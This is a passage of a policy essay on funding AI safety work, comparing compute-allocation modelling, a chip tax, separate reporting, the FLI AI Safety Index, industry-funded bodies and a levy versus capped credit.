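A regulator wants to minimise the total danger without reducing the services customers receive during the takeoff period by more than 11.5 percent or delaying any capability by more than a year. It can take the extra safety compute from customers, who then get less service now, or from capability research. Slowing research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also keeps the lab longer at each dangerous level and makes customers wait longer for the best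 models.

In the baseline, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than one taken from customers. Whether it is worth the delay depends on what happens to the research chips once the lab has finished:

| Customers' share of compute afterwards | Danger removed per unit of lost service, taking from customers | Taking from capability research | Cheaper source |
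|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

When customers can use the freed chips, they lose a lot if the lab finishes late. Gan values services by the square root of compute, and in this comparison customers have 35.2 percent of compute before the lab finishes. In the first row they have 95 percent afterward, so finishing raises the value of their services by √(95/35.2) − 1, or 64 percent, compared with only 13 percent in the second row. The loss is the same for both sources when customers end up with 63.5 percent.

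At this budget, the timing of safety work matters more than where its compute comes from. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety, taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and gradually reduces the share, the chance falls to 51 percent, because knowledge gained early protects against all later risks.

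The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says none of these numbers are estimates. The answer on who should give up compute also changes easily. If capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it sacrifices less, whatever customers could do with the freed chips. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests taking the compute from capability research, although the figure also includes free users and internal use.

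The model measures services rather than money and doesn't cover work outside the lab, so it can't be used to estimate how much a fellowship is worth. But it suggests that legislators should care whether a developer contributes chips or cash, because lending outside safety researchers chips taken from capability research delays dangerous capabilities, while a cash levy passed on to customers through higher prices may not. The loan works less well if the researchers' findings also make models more capable. In Gan's tests of fixed rules, not knowing whether safety work has this side effect raises catastrophe risk by up to 5.9 percentage points at the baseline budget when customers can use the freed chips.

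#### A tax on AI chips

Gan mentions only in passing that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research. Stanford GSB (2026) also lists the tax among Jones's ideas for slowing the AI race.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from US policymakers' valuation of a life at roughly $10 million. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. In most of the cases he considers, his model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or around $300 billion a year for the United States. In about a third of his simulations, though, the best amount is zero. The argument depends on how well the spending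 works, and it supports more safety work of every kind, including direct work.

A tax on chips would be a clumsy way to raise the money. Bayesian Investor's *Compute tax* (2026) concedes that such a tax has significant deadweight costs, meaning that it prevents useful activity. It defends the tax against Brian Albrecht, who calls it "a REALLY dumb idea", but only for an emergency in which ordinary taxes already raise nearly all they can and a government still risks a debt spiral. A chip tax would also make it more expensive for a developer to test its own models. Exempting chips used for testing would require the regulator to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is one of the problems a levy was supposed to avoid. The tax makes more sense for people who want developers to buy fewer chips anyway.

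### Separate reporting

Recognition is much easier to set up, since it needs little more than a form that lists the two kinds of work separately. Non-profit hospitals in the United States have used such a form for years. They report "community benefit", including free care for poor patients, to the tax authority to justify their tax exemption. A separate part of the form covers "community building", such as housing, economic development and coalition building. A hospital may report a community-building project as community benefit if it meets the definition, but it can't report the same cost in both parts.

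This precedent partly favours field-building, because medical research and the training of health professionals count as community benefit. An AI regulator that copied the form would have to decide whether a fellowship is more like a medical residency, which counts, or a housing project, which is reported separately. The form separates the two kinds of work, but federal tax law sets no minimum amount of community benefit for that separation to protect.

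The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has a stricter rule. Under the first version of its net-zero standard, from 2021, a company must cut emissions from its own operations, suppliers and products. The initiative also encourages it to pay for climate projects elsewhere, but those don't count towards the target. If a company has promised to cut 100,000 tonnes, cuts 80,000 and pays for a forest that absorbs 50,000, it has still missed its target by 20,000. A company must cut roughly 90 percent of its emissions before it may balance the remainder by permanently removing carbon from the air.

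Separate reporting for AI would first need better accounting. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, but the estimate covered a single week in 2026 and relied on best-effort labels. Anthropic also says it plans its compute as one pool and doesn't assess it by individual workload.

#### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) already gives developers some recognition for indirect work. In July 2026, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One of the four indicators in the "existential safety" domain is support for outside safety research, including funding, mentoring and access to models. The other three are the company's strategy, its internal monitoring and its own technical research. Policy engagement, which is close to advocacy, is one of ten indicators in another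 domain.

Supporting outside research can therefore raise a company's grade, but probably not by much. Reviewers choose their own weights within a domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domains. If they weighted the domain's four indicators equally, support for outside research would make up 1/24 of the total. Improving by a whole letter on this indicator, say from C to B, would add about 0.04 points to the overall score. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, so that would raise its letter grade. A company with the best possible mark on this indicator and an F on everything else would score 0.18, an F.

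The index lets indirect work make up for weak direct work, within narrow limits. The method sets no minimum for direct work, and because it uses an average, any strength can offset any weakness. In practice, the panel graded strictly. The highest mark for existential safety was a D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. The institute doesn't publish marks for individual indicators, so readers can't tell how much their outside grants helped.

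A public register could improve on the index by grading the two kinds of work separately and never averaging the grades. It should also separate funding from model access, which supports direct work. But the index has an advantage over a register that lists only good deeds, because it can lower a company's grade for what the company tells lawmakers. The institute criticised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI because their safety messages didn't match their commercial conduct and their positions on legislation.

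Reputation does little to influence a company that doesn't mind a bad grade. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in this edition and, for the first time since the first edition, didn't return the institute's survey. Arbel (2026) is more optimistic. In *Catalytic Regulation*, he proposes a presidential medal for AI safety, which perhaps three organisations would win each year on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools. He points to the Baldrige Award for quality management, which has no cash prize. One government-commissioned analysis credited it with benefits of about 820 times its costs. A ratio that large is somewhat suspect, because well-run companies are the most likely to compete for such an award and many would have improved anyway. Still, a medal would cost little, and winning one wouldn't reduce the direct work an organisation owes.

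### Industry-funded bodies

Developers could also pool their money. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates US brokers and is funded by the industry and supervised by a federal agency. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. A joint body could require every developer to run the same tests, such as expert red-teaming before release, so that no company falls behind by being careful. Industry funding would also let it pay market salaries, which government agencies usually can't.

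This would mostly pay for supervision of direct work, though the same body could also use its members' dues to fund research. The body would not be fully independent of its members, because every member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency, and staff on loan from the labs would help write the audit rules. Mark replies that any form of regulation risks capture and that developers already influence policy through opaque lobbying, which a formal public process would replace. But the proposal wouldn't stop them from lobbying as well. The independent directors would need a clear majority, at least on decisions about grants.

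The AI industry already has a small research fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It pays outside researchers to study subjects such as how to evaluate dangerous capabilities. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until the institute closed in 2025 and the Forum took over. The Forum, an industry body, now runs a fund for research that may embarrass its own members, though there is no sign that it has misused this position.

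The fund's small size is the clearer problem. Its initial budget was just over a third of the $30 million gift in the opening case, and less than a tenth of what Britain's gambling levy raises every year. Voluntary pooling makes cooperation easier but does little about the shortage of shared research, because each company still gains by letting the others pay. Compulsory dues would fix that and make the fund quite similar to a levy.

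### Comparison with capped credit

The four arrangements look like this for the developer in the opening case, assuming it spends only what the law requires and uses its full credit. The credit has a 10 percent cap and counts indirect work at half value.

| Arrangement | Direct work | Indirect work | Total cost | Who chooses the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped credit | $270 million | $60 million | $330 million | The developer, within the eligibility rules |
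| Levy | $300 million | $30 million | $330 million | Public bodies |
| Separate reporting | $300 million | Whatever it decides to give | $300 million plus gifts | The developer |
| Joint fund with compulsory dues | $300 million | $30 million | $330 million | A board that includes companies |

Capped credit and the levy cost the developer the same, but capped credit shifts $30 million from direct to indirect work. That shift is worthwhile only if the indirect work reduces risk more than the direct work it replaces, and under the levy the regulator doesn't have to guess whether it does. The levy also removes the need to test additionality for each company, since the developer pays regardless of what it had planned to do.

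The levy can also add less to total safety spending than it raises. A developer that voluntarily spends $400 million on its own models can cut that to $370 million to pay the levy, because the law prevents cuts only below $300 million. A government can also cut its existing research budget by as much as the levy raises, leaving the field with no extra money. Ring-fencing, which Britain uses, stops ministers from spending the levy on other things, such as roads, but not from reducing other grants.

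Separate reporting protects direct work just as well and is the easiest option to pass, but it may produce few fellowships. A joint fund with compulsory dues also protects direct work. It uses the companies' expertise better than a levy does, but it is somewhat less independent.

### The objection that a levy is a tax

Opponents can say that the levy does better in this comparison but may never be enacted, because it is a tax and legislatures often refuse taxes. In California, for example, a tax increase needs a two-thirds vote in each house, while an ordinary safety law needs a simple majority. A developer may also accept a duty to spend $330 million that it controls but fight a $30 million levy that it doesn't. In April 2026 Arbel saw little political support in the United States even for ordinary safety mandates, and he recommended tax credits partly because they impose no compliance costs.

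The politics have changed since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None of the features it describes is a levy, and only one of the bills has a Republican sponsor. But Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three, would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model, and Britain enforces its gambling levy through licences, which work in much the same way. The British levy also survived a change of government between the consultation on it in 2023 and its introduction. It helped that gambling companies were already used to contributing.

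Supporters of a levy can add that credit also burdens the public. When a regulator lets a developer skip $30 million of testing, the public bears extra risk that doesn't appear in any budget. A legislature that would refuse to spend $30 million on fellowships should hesitate before supporting them by letting developers skip testing.

This reply is a strong answer to the claim that credit saves the public money, but a levy would still need enough votes to pass. If lawmakers reject it, they can still require developers to report indirect work separately and let them decide how much to give. Capped credit with a higher spending requirement becomes attractive only if those gifts are too small, and raising the requirement would also take a vote.
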